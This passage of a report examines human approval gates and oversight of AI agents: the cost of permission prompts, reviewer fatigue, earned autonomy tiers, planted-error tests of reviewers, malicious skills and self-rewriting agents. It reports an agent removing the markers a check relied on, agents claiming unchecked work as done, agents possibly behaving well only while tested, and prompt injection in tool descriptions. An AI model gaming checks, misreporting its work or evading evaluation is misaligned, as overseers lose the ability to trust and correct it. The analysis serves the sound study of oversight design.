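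### When asking pays

Yan's figures can be used to estimate when a prompt is worth its cost. Let p be the chance that an action is bad, L the loss if a bad action goes ahead, d the chance that the reviewer stops it, and c the cost of asking. Without a prompt, the expected loss is p·L. With one, the owner pays c and still suffers the loss whenever the reviewer misses a bad action. Asking is cheaper if

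c + p·(1 − d)·L < p·L

which simplifies to

p·d·L > c

People asked to approve every action spent 142.1 seconds on 18 prompts, or 7.9 seconds each, which costs about $0.13 per prompt at an assumed $60 an hour. They stopped about 60% of the overreach, so d is 0.6. If one action in a hundred is bad, a prompt is worthwhile when the possible loss is above $0.13 ÷ (0.01 × 0.6), or about $22. A prompt is therefore just about worthwhile before a $25 purchase, but almost certainly not before reading a public web page.

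The cost in this calculation is too low for most workplaces, since it leaves out the agent's waiting time and the effort of returning to other work. Reviewers also refuse some good actions. If f is the chance of that and V is the value lost each time, the condition becomes

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·V

Yan's participants refused about 6% of the required actions. If each mistaken refusal costs one dollar, the break-even loss rises from $22 to about $32.

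A worse problem is that d doesn't stay fixed. In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, it was much lower late in a session than early on. With the cost per prompt held at $0.13 and one action in a hundred bad, the break-even loss rises steeply:

| Chance that the reviewer stops a bad action | Where the figure comes from | Asking pays above a loss of about |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Yan, approval of every action | $22 |
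| 17% | Anthropic's testers, early prompts | $77 |
| 5% | Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | $260 |

The drop from 60% to 17% reflects different people and requests. Only the drop from 17% to 5% is a possible effect of fatigue.

Each unnecessary prompt therefore takes up the reviewer's time and also weakens their attention to later prompts. Suppose a session includes one action with a 1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss. A prompt before that action prevents an expected $17 of loss if the reviewer has a 17% chance of stopping the bad case, and $5 if the chance is 5%. If fifty trivial prompts come first and lower the chance from 17% to 5%, they cost $12 in lost protection and about $6.60 in time. That comes to 37 cents each, nearly three times the cost of the time alone.

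Tired reviewers also answer faster, so each of their prompts costs less. If a reviewer takes one second per click and has a 5% chance of stopping a bad action, a prompt breaks even at a possible loss of only about $33. But when the possible loss is $1,000, a prompt prevents $6 of expected loss with an attentive reviewer and 50 cents with a tired one. An owner who checks only whether prompts save more than they cost could keep a gate that stops just 5% of bad actions.

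The rule also applies to a choice between two prompts. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, replacing the short description with the consequence screen raised d from 0.45 to about 0.76 and added 17 seconds, worth 28 cents at the same wage. If one request in a hundred is harmful, the extra reading is worthwhile when the possible loss exceeds about $91. Participants also rated the consequence screen considerably more demanding, so an owner would want to save it for the few actions that matter most.

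Screening helps by raising p among the requests that reach a person. If one in five of the requests a screening model forwards is bad, the break-even loss falls from $22 to about $1.10. The owner still bears the losses from bad requests the model misses.

When the possible loss is very large, asking for approval is nearly always worthwhile but not necessarily sufficient. With a 1% chance of a million-dollar loss and a reviewer who stops 60% of bad actions, approval cuts the expected loss from $10,000 to $4,000. If the owner can do without the action, blocking it with a sandbox or by withholding a credential would remove the remaining $4,000.

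### Choosing the moment in a long task

This rule treats each action separately. In a long task, an early mistake can spoil every later step, so the timing of the user's checks matters. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, calculated the best times to check. They first watched eight people use existing agents. When something looked wrong at the end, people usually searched from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

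Their model turns this pattern into expected time. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i and will next check at step j. The expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = t_check + P·T\*(j) + Σₘ qₘ·[t_diagnose + t_correct + t_redo + T\*(m − 1)]

Here P is the chance that every step since the last check is right, and qₘ is the chance that the first mistake is at step m. T\*(j) is the shortest expected time to finish from step j. If the work is right, the user spends time only on the check. If it's wrong, the user also spends time finding the mistake, explaining the correction and waiting for the agent to repeat the steps. A program works backwards from the last step to find the best next check for every possible starting point.

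Zhou and colleagues tested the resulting schedule on 48 people using a simulated agent for shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps. They set the schedule for an agent that gets 87.5% to 93% of its steps right, which means it completes a whole task without error only about one time in three. Compared with a single check at the end, scheduled checks cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The schedule cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When the mistake came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower.

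Every run in the comparison contained a mistake. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would normally contain none, and extra checks only add time to those runs. The saving is therefore likely to be smaller than 13.54% in ordinary use.

The model also assumes that a user who checks will recognise a mistake, in effect setting d at 1. Yan's results suggest this is optimistic, and in the earlier observations people failed to identify a mistake in 5 of 40 runs. The only loss in the model is time, and redoing the work repairs every error. That is reasonable for a badly edited photograph, but redoing the work can't undo an agent's reading private messages or sending an email. Zhou and colleagues recognise this and suggest studying mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

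### Automation bias and the effort of saying no

One possible reason people miss bad requests is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or proposal without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence on general-purpose AI, cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

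In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), participants looked at ten tables from company reports and judged whether a figure for greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI, was right. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the correct one.

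As the safety report describes, people who had to type the correct figure made fewer corrections and missed more errors. But the extra effort also discouraged them from changing figures that were already right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though that difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics.

This balance would differ at an approval gate, where missing a dangerous action usually does much more harm than refusing a harmless one. Refusing should therefore take no more effort than approving. In Yan's simulation, each took one click. With a coding agent, refusing often means typing an explanation or finding another way to finish the job. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct them, which would remove the incentive to approve a suggestion just to avoid correcting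 it.

Some obvious remedies did little in the experiment. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, though it was only £0.75. It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. The safety report cites other research in which early experience of a system strongly affected later behaviour. A bad first impression may therefore make people more careful in some settings, but an owner can't rely on it.

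Attitudes towards AI mattered more. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also raised some false alarms. Fewer than half the participants had completed the attitude survey, so this finding rests on a smaller group. Still, the people who answer an agent's approval prompts are the ones who chose to use it, and they probably like AI more than average.

People also caught more of the errors that were visible on the surface, finding 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. Yan's results similarly varied by type of action. People who had to approve every action stopped 12% of the airport calls and 79% of the public posts. A single value of d for all requests hides most of this variation, so an owner should estimate it separately for each kind of request.

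Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so they can't tell how many of the missed errors came from automation bias and how many from the difficulty of the task. People may also err in the opposite direction, by rejecting correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public, and in both groups rejecting correct advice was more common than accepting wrong advice. Participants made an identification themselves before seeing an AI's advice. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of cases, and the cadets did so in 3.9%.

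The order of events may explain some of the contrast with Yan's participants. The cadets and the public had committed to an answer before they received advice, while a person at a permission prompt starts from the agent's proposal. A gate could likewise have reviewers write down what the task requires before they see the request. That would take far longer than 7.9 seconds, so by the rule above it would be worthwhile only where the possible loss is large.

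## Autonomy levels that an agent earns by its record

With trust tiers, an owner can concentrate careful review on an agent's early work. The results form a record, and if the record is good enough, the agent moves up a tier.

### The Digital Apprentice

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, describe an agent that learns how one professional works and gains independence one skill at a time. It might answer routine questions alone while still only drafting replies to difficult ones. Each skill sits in one of four tiers:

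| Tier | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0 | Observe people at work, with no output | Decides when observation ends |
| L0 | Write drafts in isolation | Reviews every draft before it takes effect |
| L1 | Prepare outputs for use | Approves each output before it has any outside effect |
| L2 | Carry out the skill alone, under continuous monitoring | Steps in only for exceptions |

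To leave the observation tier, a skill needs only a person's authorisation after a set number of sessions. Every later promotion also depends on the agent's record. The software divides its outputs for that skill into successive windows of equal size and calculates the share that a person had to correct, written ρ(W) for a window W. It allows promotion only if all of these conditions hold:

ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃)  and  ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ  and  (no scorer, or Q = 1)  and  H = 1

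For the agent to be promoted, the correction rate in the latest window, Wₜ, must be lower than it was three windows earlier and no higher than a fixed limit τ. If the owner has a validated program for scoring quality, enough of the outputs must also reach an acceptable score (Q = 1). Promotion also requires H = 1, which is possible only if a person has recorded an authorisation.

The software moves a skill down without waiting for human approval when the skill's correction rate rises above a second limit, or when incoming requests look too different from those the agent has handled before. To regain the tier, the agent has to pass the whole test again and get a new authorisation.

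An agent that never needs correcting would never qualify, because the rule requires improvement and its correction rate can't fall below zero. An agent of constant, mediocre quality would beat its earlier correction rate by luck a little under half the time. Most of the protection therefore comes from the limit τ, for which Weber and Taneja give no value.

A low correction rate may also mean that the reviewer has stopped checking. Suppose one output in five is wrong every month. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors corrects 12% of the outputs. If approval fatigue lowers the catch rate to 20%, the reviewer corrects only 4%. The agent has not improved, but its record now shows a low and falling correction rate. Weber and Taneja recognise this weakness and recommend testing reviewers periodically with planted errors.

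Weber and Taneja tested only part of the design. In their pilot, one language model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and another scored the answers on six qualities, such as whether the advice was realistic. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system turned the professional's material into guides to method and style. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed, and switching to another way of generating answers restored it. They report no confidence intervals, and the answers were scored before any human checked them. They didn't promote or demote any agent in the pilot, so the promotion rule is untested.

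### Three other ways to climb

Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda (2025), in *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines*, apply tiers to software delivery, the work of testing a change and releasing it to users. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, propose a "trust gradient" for agents that do a company's office work. Amazon's cloud business offers a scoring system for agents of any kind in AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*. All three have four tiers:

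| | Baqar and colleagues | Larsen and Moghaddam | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier | Recommends only | Drafts but never acts | Reads and lists only |
| Second tier | Acts after approval | Acts after approval | Also writes, with approval for high-risk actions |
| Third tier | Acts alone within narrow limits | Acts alone while a person checks a sample | Executes and modifies, with anomalies flagged for review |
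| Top tier | Acts alone, with continuous audit and a kill switch | Acts alone, with audit afterwards | Full access, with audit afterwards |
| Record for promotion | 85% accuracy over 30 decisions, then 90% agreement with approvers over 50 actions, then 95% success and no policy violations over 100 deployments | Left open | A high score sustained over 50 actions |
| Who promotes | Experts and automated tests validate the record | A person | Software |
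| Automatic demotion | None described | After a severe decline in performance | When safety falls below a floor or software detects an attack |

Baqar and colleagues publish exact thresholds, but their case study is weak evidence that the thresholds work. It covers a web service whose agent spent two weeks in the lowest tier, two in the second and four in the third, so it never reached the top. They describe the results as "anonymized/simulated", and the table and the text disagree. The average time to release a change falls from 4.8 to 3.6 hours in the table but from 5.2 to 3.4 hours in the text. People overrode 12.6% of the agent's proposals in the table and 14.3% in the text. Either figure puts acceptance below the paper's own 90% threshold, so the agent didn't meet it unless agreement was higher in the weeks before the agent began to act alone.

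Larsen and Moghaddam focus on who can change a tier. Their agents share a store of text files, including one for each skill that contains its instructions and trust level. A sales agent could be in the top tier for assessing new customers and the lowest for negotiating contracts. Agents may revise the instructions, but the system rejects their attempts to edit the trust level. Only a person can raise it, though a simple program without a language model may lower it. This stops an agent from granting itself access, the loophole that Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated with O'Hara.

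A written trust level has no effect unless something enforces it. In Larsen and Moghaddam's design, ordinary software checks the level against a verified copy of the file just before each outside action. It doesn't check the content, so a trusted skill can still send the wrong data. Larsen and Moghaddam argue for this design but report no deployment. They also suggest judging a trial mainly by how soon a skill reaches full autonomy, with declines in performance and reversals as a check. That would give managers a reason to promote skills early.

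AWS lets software promote agents without any human involvement. The software gives each agent a score from 0 to 100, weighted 25% for accuracy, 20% each for safety, consistency and compliance, and 15% for efficiency. The upper three tiers begin at 41, 71 and 91. To enter one, an agent must keep its score at least five points above the tier's lower boundary, which stops agents near a boundary from moving back and forth between tiers. If one agent delegates work to another, the lower of their two tiers applies.

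A high average can hide a poor safety score. An agent with perfect marks on everything else and 81 for safety would score 96.2 overall, enough for the top tier. AWS also caps the safety score according to how often operators reject the agent's proposals, but an agent scoring 81 could still have had up to 19% of its proposals rejected. The separate safety floor is meant to catch such cases, but AWS gives no figure for it.

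### Levels named after the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines five levels by what remains for the user to do:

1. An operator makes the plans and calls on the agent for help.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent.
3. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
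4. An approver signs off consequential actions and helps when the agent gets stuck.
5. An observer can only watch, or shut the agent down.

The essay treats the level as the developer's choice, not a rank that a capable agent deserves. For instance, a very capable agent may stay at the second level because its user wants to practise a skill. Zheng and colleagues separate capability from permission in much the same way at ExxonMobil.

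Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer submits a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below the level claimed. The body runs its own private tests before issuing a certificate. A change to the model, its tools or its setting can invalidate the certificate. The developer then has to renew it, through a quicker procedure if the change is minor. The main advantage over promotion inside a company is that the people who want the agent to have more autonomy don't judge the evidence for it.

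The essay also proposes a way to measure an agent's level. Evaluators first run the agent with no help. If it falls short of a target success rate, they add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it reaches the target. The least help it needs to get there determines its level. This measures how much help an agent needs but not how much damage it does when it fails. An agent that finishes 95% of its tasks alone might do something disastrous in the other 5%.

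### How much a short record proves

Baqar and colleagues' numerical thresholds rest on few cases. An agent needs 26 correct recommendations out of 30 to clear the first, since 25 would be only 83%. The 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy of an agent that scores 26 runs from about 69% to 96%. An agent that is right 75% of the time would pass about one attempt in ten, and one that is right 90% of the time would fail about one in six. The design sets no limit on attempts, and in five separate tries the 75% agent would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once.

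A mistake at the first bar does limited harm, because a person still approves every action in the next tier. The second bar matters more, because an agent that clears it can act alone. An agent that agrees with its approvers 45 times out of 50 may have a true agreement rate as low as 78%.

The last bar demands no policy violations in 100 deployments. Let p be the chance that any one deployment violates policy. If each deployment is independent of the others, the chance of 100 clean ones is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The largest p that a clean run leaves plausible is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

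(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

A perfect record over 100 deployments is still consistent with a true violation rate of nearly 3%, or about 30 violations in the next 1,000 deployments. An owner could accept that if each violation were one retry too many of a failed test, but not if each were a release with critical security flaws.

By the same calculation, an owner needs about 3/r cases in a row without a violation to rule out a violation rate of r with 95% confidence. For a rate of one in a thousand, that means roughly 3,000 deployments, which would take more than two and a half years at the 3.2 deployments a day in Baqar and colleagues' table.

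*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) requires a calculation of this kind, known as a power analysis, before any promotion. It acknowledges that some actions therefore can't earn more autonomy from the owner's own record, even if every outcome has been clean. It also discusses a proposal that an action should qualify once people approve about 95% of the agent's proposals unchanged. That figure comes from one practitioner's article, which reports no measurement to support it. The book treats a rise in unchanged approvals as evidence against promotion if people also have to reverse more of the agent's actions.

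The record also depends on what counts as a success. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 sessions in which one developer worked with a coding agent. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended with no check after the last edit (95% interval: 17.1% to 35.7%). The agent marked 322 to-do items complete after editing, and 186 of them had no check between the edit and the mark. A record built from the agent's own reports would count all 186 as successes.

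Their software could detect that a check had run but not whether it had passed, so the true gap may be larger. It also couldn't detect tests that the developer ran by hand outside the tool, which would make the gap smaller. One developer's sessions can't give a general rate, but they are a good reason to require independent evidence of success. Khan and Kumar K S include this requirement in their proposed tiers, which let an agent hand back work without step-by-step approval only if it has independent proof for each claim of completion or flags the claim as unproven.

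### Whether the record carries over

The main objection to earned autonomy is that promotion changes the job, and a longer record doesn't resolve this. While a person approves every action, that person can stop a bad release the agent proposes. After promotion, the agent has to recognise the danger itself. A hundred routine releases are also weak evidence of how it would handle a rare and delicate change to a database. The calculations above assume that future cases resemble past ones, and promotion makes that less likely.

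The objection is more serious if the agent can tell when someone is assessing it. It might then behave carefully until it is promoted and differently afterwards. The agent needn't be hostile to do this, since training might have taught it to be more cautious in situations that look like tests. However high the owner sets the bar, a record of past behaviour can't rule this out. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) lists agents that recognise tests among its open research questions.

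One partial solution is to promote an agent separately for each skill. This makes each step smaller, because success with one kind of work doesn't count towards another. But it also leaves less evidence for each decision, since an agent that spreads 100 actions evenly over ten skills has only ten cases for each. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) says an owner should also check whether old evidence still applies to the powers the agent would hold after promotion. Its promotion rule covers any change that would allow even one consequential request that the old limits blocked.

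After an agent is promoted, people can keep assessing it by checking a sample of its outputs. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, has teams without past data start by checking 20% of outputs in the third of its four tiers. At that rate, the agent will have made five errors, on average, by the time a checker who catches every error in the sample finds the first one. If the checker catches 60% of them, the average rises to about eight. Sampling therefore suits work whose errors people can undo.

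Sampling also helps with agents that recognise tests, if people choose the sample at random from real work the agent has already finished, because there is then no separate test to recognise. AWS instead mixes artificial cases with known answers into a small share of the agent's traffic. These are easier to grade, but a capable agent may spot them.

The evidence for an agent's autonomy level can also be made to expire. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent whose assessment expires after one month, or sooner if its model, tools or controls change materially. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* likewise treats a record as evidence about one version of the model, its instructions and the software around it. AWS retests an agent after every change to its instructions, configuration or tools, and a single unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test blocks the new version.

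But letting evidence expire makes it harder to build a long record. At 3.2 deployments a day, there are only 96 in a month. If all evidence expired after a month, the owner could never establish that even a flawless agent's violation rate was below about 3%. The owner has to rely on older evidence, find evidence elsewhere, or withhold the most dangerous powers from the agent.

Fast demotion limits how long a bad promotion lasts. Under *HAIF*, any team member can demote an agent without formal approval, and a critical error demotes it at once. AWS also restores the last version of the agent that worked well. Demotion and restoration both depend on someone or something noticing the problem. Weber and Taneja's correction rate is a poor way to detect problems in their top tier, where people step in only for exceptions, because the rate may be low when hardly anyone reads the outputs. Reviewing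 a random sample of outputs would make the rate more informative.

### Testing the reviewers

Human approvals supply much of the record, so an owner also needs to know whether the reviewers are paying attention. Hsu and colleagues propose checking this in banks and other financial companies. Each deployed agent would have an Agent Reliability Profile, a document that sets out what the agent may do, under what conditions and on what evidence. A Profile covers only the conditions it names, like a permit for a driverless car.

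In one of the Profile's tiers, a person approves every material action. A loan agent might fill in an application, for example, but wait for approval before each entry into the bank's systems. To qualify for this tier, an agent needs an approval log showing that reviewers take time, sometimes change proposals and sometimes reject them, not just an approval button. If reviewers accept nearly everything by reflex, the Profile puts the agent in the next tier up, where an agent handles whole tasks and asks for help only when it needs it.

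The log alone can mislead about how carefully a reviewer reads. Few rejections may mean that the agent is good rather than that the reviewer is careless. Slow answers don't prove careful reading either, as Yan's screening group showed. Hsu and colleagues therefore have the system occasionally show the reviewer a proposal with a planted material error, such as a wrong income on a loan application. If the reviewer approves it, the system blocks it before it takes effect.

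The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is an estimate of d, the chance that a reviewer stops a bad action. Anthropic measured something similar once with hired testers, while Hsu and colleagues would measure it repeatedly among the people who approve actions at work.

An owner could also use the result to adjust the agent's record by dividing the correction rate by the catch rate. In the example of the tiring reviewer, 12% divided by 60% and 4% divided by 20% both give a true error rate of 20%, and the agent's apparent improvement disappears. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

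The same statistics apply to testing reviewers with planted errors as to promoting agents. A reviewer who catches 18 out of 20 planted errors may have a true catch rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. If one request in a hundred is a plant, those 20 tests take 2,000 requests. More frequent plants would measure the catch rate sooner but take more of the reviewer's time, and might teach reviewers to look for plants instead of real problems.

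Hsu and colleagues haven't yet tried the method on real deployments, and they set no pass mark. They say it needs calibration, as well as protections so that employers don't use it to punish workers. They also leave open whether catching planted errors predicts how someone will respond to a rare real one. They suggest forcing reviewers whose attention fades to engage more closely at the riskiest points. If that fails, they argue, an agent that needs no approval but reliably stops in a safe state may be safer than one that depends on an inattentive person.

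## Agents that install new skills or rewrite themselves

An agent that gains a tool or changes its own code is partly a new agent, so its track record may no longer apply. Some gates therefore require human approval of the change before the altered agent does any work.

### Tools an agent finds while it works

Many agents find tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside services. The application that runs the agent connects to one or more MCP servers and sends each a `tools/list` request. Each server returns the name, ordinary-language description and inputs of every tool it offers. The model reads these entries and picks a tool, and the application sends a `tools/call` request to run it. An owner who approves the connection may therefore approve tools that nobody on the owner's side has looked at.

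The tool's developer writes the description, and as Yan points out, no central authority checks that it covers everything the tool does. A tool described as a weather lookup could also copy the user's messages. The description could contain a prompt injection aimed at the model that reads it.

Yan used a model to sort tools by their descriptions. For 69 of 100 tools it hadn't seen before, the model listed exactly the same possible actions as human annotators. Yan had deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the model would probably do better on ordinary ones. But the annotators also worked from the descriptions, without running the tools or reading their code, so even a perfect score would show only that the model interprets developers' claims correctly.

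Yan's software classifies each tool once, when it first finds it, and saves the label. If the server later changes what the tool does without changing its description, the software still uses the old label to choose which permission rule applies. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this kind of remembered check.

### Skills from public registries

A skill is a folder of written instructions for one kind of work, often with scripts that the agent can run. When a task calls for a skill, the agent reads the instructions and follows them using the permissions it already has. Public registries offer skills for download, as app stores do for apps. A skill usually goes through two gates, the registry's scan before or after listing and the user's decision to install it.

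Researchers have found that a small share of the skills in these registries are harmful. One dataset listed in *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) has 98,380 records and 157 malicious skills, or about one in 630. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scan of about 150,000 skills from seven registries. The scanner flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400 as malicious, or about one in 375. At that rate, someone who installed 20 skills at random would have about a 5% chance of getting at least one malicious skill. The true rate could be higher, because nobody reviewed the skills the scanner passed.

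The ClawHub registry already checked skills with its own moderation engine and the malware service VirusTotal. Skills.sh used outside scanners from Gen, Socket and Snyk, and Skills Directory advertised security checks. Despite these checks, *MalSkills* reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills across the three registries, although the platforms had yet to confirm the findings.

Scanning for malicious skills is hard partly because they are rare. Suppose a scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a registry of 150,000 skills, 400 of them malicious, it would flag 380 malicious skills and about 1,500 harmless ones. Blocking every flagged skill would anger many honest developers, and reviewing each one by hand would require reviewers who stay alert even though about four in five flagged skills are harmless.

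A search for malicious skills also misses well-meant ones that give an agent too much power. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites Koc and colleagues, who compared three scanners on 67,453 skill versions and observed that a skill with harmless content can still be risky if it grants excessive authority. For example, a backup skill written in good faith might request access to every file on the computer.

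The remedy is to approve the skill and its permissions separately. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) states that creating a capability must not confer authority, and recommends isolation, least privilege and permissions that expire. Under this rule, installing the backup skill would teach the agent how to make backups, but the owner would still decide which folders it may read.

### When the agent does the choosing

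Some agents look for new tools themselves, which makes the agent the first reviewer. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents do this job. They hid malicious code in eight popular GitHub projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused 7.28% of the samples. When told to assess each project's safety first, that model refused 69.0%.

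Agents also write their own tools. Shao and colleagues tested agents on 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and the agent might build a tool for it. The second was similar but contained a danger, such as an archive designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Averaged over eight models, the agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely.

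In a little under half of those cases, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. Inspecting the tool at installation couldn't have caught these failures. The models date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones may do better, but a tool's safety still depends on how and where the agent uses it.

### A proof before every rewrite

An agent can also rewrite its own code. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a theoretical machine that may change any part of its program, but only after it proves that the change is useful.

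The machine starts with a program for acting in the world and a second program that searches for proofs. It also holds a set of axioms, statements it takes as true, which describe its hardware, its starting code, what it knows of its surroundings, and its utility function. The utility function defines success, for example as the total reward expected over the rest of the machine's life. The search program tries pairs of a proposed rewrite and a proof until it proves this statement:

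utility of making this rewrite now > utility of leaving the program as it is

The machine then makes the rewrite, which may also replace the search program. If it kept its current code, it could still find a better rewrite later, so the proof must also show that waiting wouldn't be worth more. Schmidhuber therefore calls each accepted change globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility function.

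No person approves anything in Schmidhuber's design, and his stated aim was to remove the need for human effort. A serious practical weakness, which he acknowledges, is that the machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove. Nobody can yet come close to proving that a new search tool will help a language model fix software. A proof also depends on its premises, so a machine whose utility function leaves out something important could prove that a harmful rewrite is an improvement.

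### A benchmark in place of a proof

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, built around a language model that stays fixed, and keeps an archive of every working version. It repeats this cycle:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring versions that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent's test logs go to a model, which proposes one new feature.
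3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on a coding benchmark, a standard set of programming tasks.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The last step is a weak gate, because a new version doesn't have to beat its parent to enter. Zhang and colleagues wanted to keep poor versions that might lead to good ones. The benchmark score mainly affects how often a version is used to produce new ones. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

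After 80 cycles, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which uses real faults in Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The system had given itself a more precise editing tool and the ability to make several attempts and pick the best. The improvements also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model the system hadn't used during the run. With that model, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%.

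Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox with strict time limits and restricted network access. The agents could change their own Python code but not the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive. People oversaw the process by monitoring scores and code changes, and they could use the archive to trace each change to its origin. The cycle didn't wait for their approval. The researchers report no sign of malicious behaviour in the agents.

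One experiment by Zhang and colleagues produced an agent that cheated. With very long inputs, the underlying model sometimes wrote out a fake tool call and its result as text, for instance claiming that software tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers set the system to fix this. They had the software insert special markers whenever the agent really used a tool, so markers in the model's own text meant it was imitating a tool call.

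One version, node 96, reduced the model's invented results without tampering with the check and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another, node 114, scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes. It had removed the markers the check relied on, despite an instruction not to change them, so the check found nothing and the model could go on inventing results. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that cheating was more frequent when they left it visible. Node 114 could still cheat because the markers were in code it could edit.

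### Statistical tests for a change

Benchmark scores vary by chance even when no one games them, so if an agent tries enough useless changes, some will look like improvements. If each of 40 useless changes has an independent 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the chance of ever making such a mistake. Their gate has an error budget for the agent's whole series of changes, say 5%, and spends a shrinking part of it on each test. The k-th change to reach the test gets an error allowance of

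αₖ = 0.05 / [k(k + 1)]

The first test is allowed a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting a useless change, the second 0.83% and the tenth about 0.05%. These allowances never add up to more than 5%, however many tests follow. The gate must also use fresh test cases that played no part in choosing the change.

Wu and colleagues tried this on a small numerical program whose true performance at each setting they could calculate exactly. They simulated 2,000 series of 40 proposed changes. With only a screening on eight cases, 76.5% of the series adopted at least one change that didn't improve the program. With the full gate, none did, and the final program solved 77.7% of its tasks instead of 75.8%, but the gate needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations.

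A simpler rule, which applied a statistical test to every change at the usual 5% level, also made no mistakes there and cost slightly less, so this result alone does little to justify the shrinking allowance. The shrinking allowance can also reject real improvements. In a separate calculation, a modest but real gain had a 28.7% chance of passing at the 5% level, but a 4.6% chance under the shrinking allowance if it was the tenth change tested.

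Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds a similar error budget into a coding agent, using statistical tests that stay valid however often someone checks the results. On a small set of 52 SWE-bench tasks, the full system made small gains, solving 28 instead of 24 with one model and 34 instead of 29 with another.

An agent can also improve on the tasks it used to fail and get worse at those it used to do well. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, propose two conditions for this reason. The change must bring enough gain on previously failed tasks, and it must not alter performance on the others by more than a set amount. They show that

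overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)·δ

Here Z is the share of tasks the old agent fails, L is what the failed tasks contribute to the overall gain, and δ is the largest average change allowed on the rest. If the old agent fails 30% of its tasks and δ is 0.05, L must exceed 0.035.

This rule eventually stops progress. An agent that already succeeds on 97% of its tasks can raise its success rate by at most 0.03, but with the same δ the rule would require a gain of more than 0.048. Cai and colleagues suggest measuring each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the worst case, which lets the agent improve further but requires more evidence.

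### How a better score can hide weaker safety

All these tests measure whether the agent does its tasks better. They can't detect a loss of safety unless safety is part of the score. Shao and colleagues measured what happens to safety when agents learn from ordinary work, with no attacker involved. They used requests for harmful code before and after the agents improved themselves:

| What changed | Harmful requests refused, before | After | After a corrective instruction |
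|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of strategies from past coding tasks | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow tuned on a coding benchmark | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

In the first case, the agent spent three rounds summarising what had worked on SWE-bench. The underlying model didn't change. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules recovered only part of the loss.

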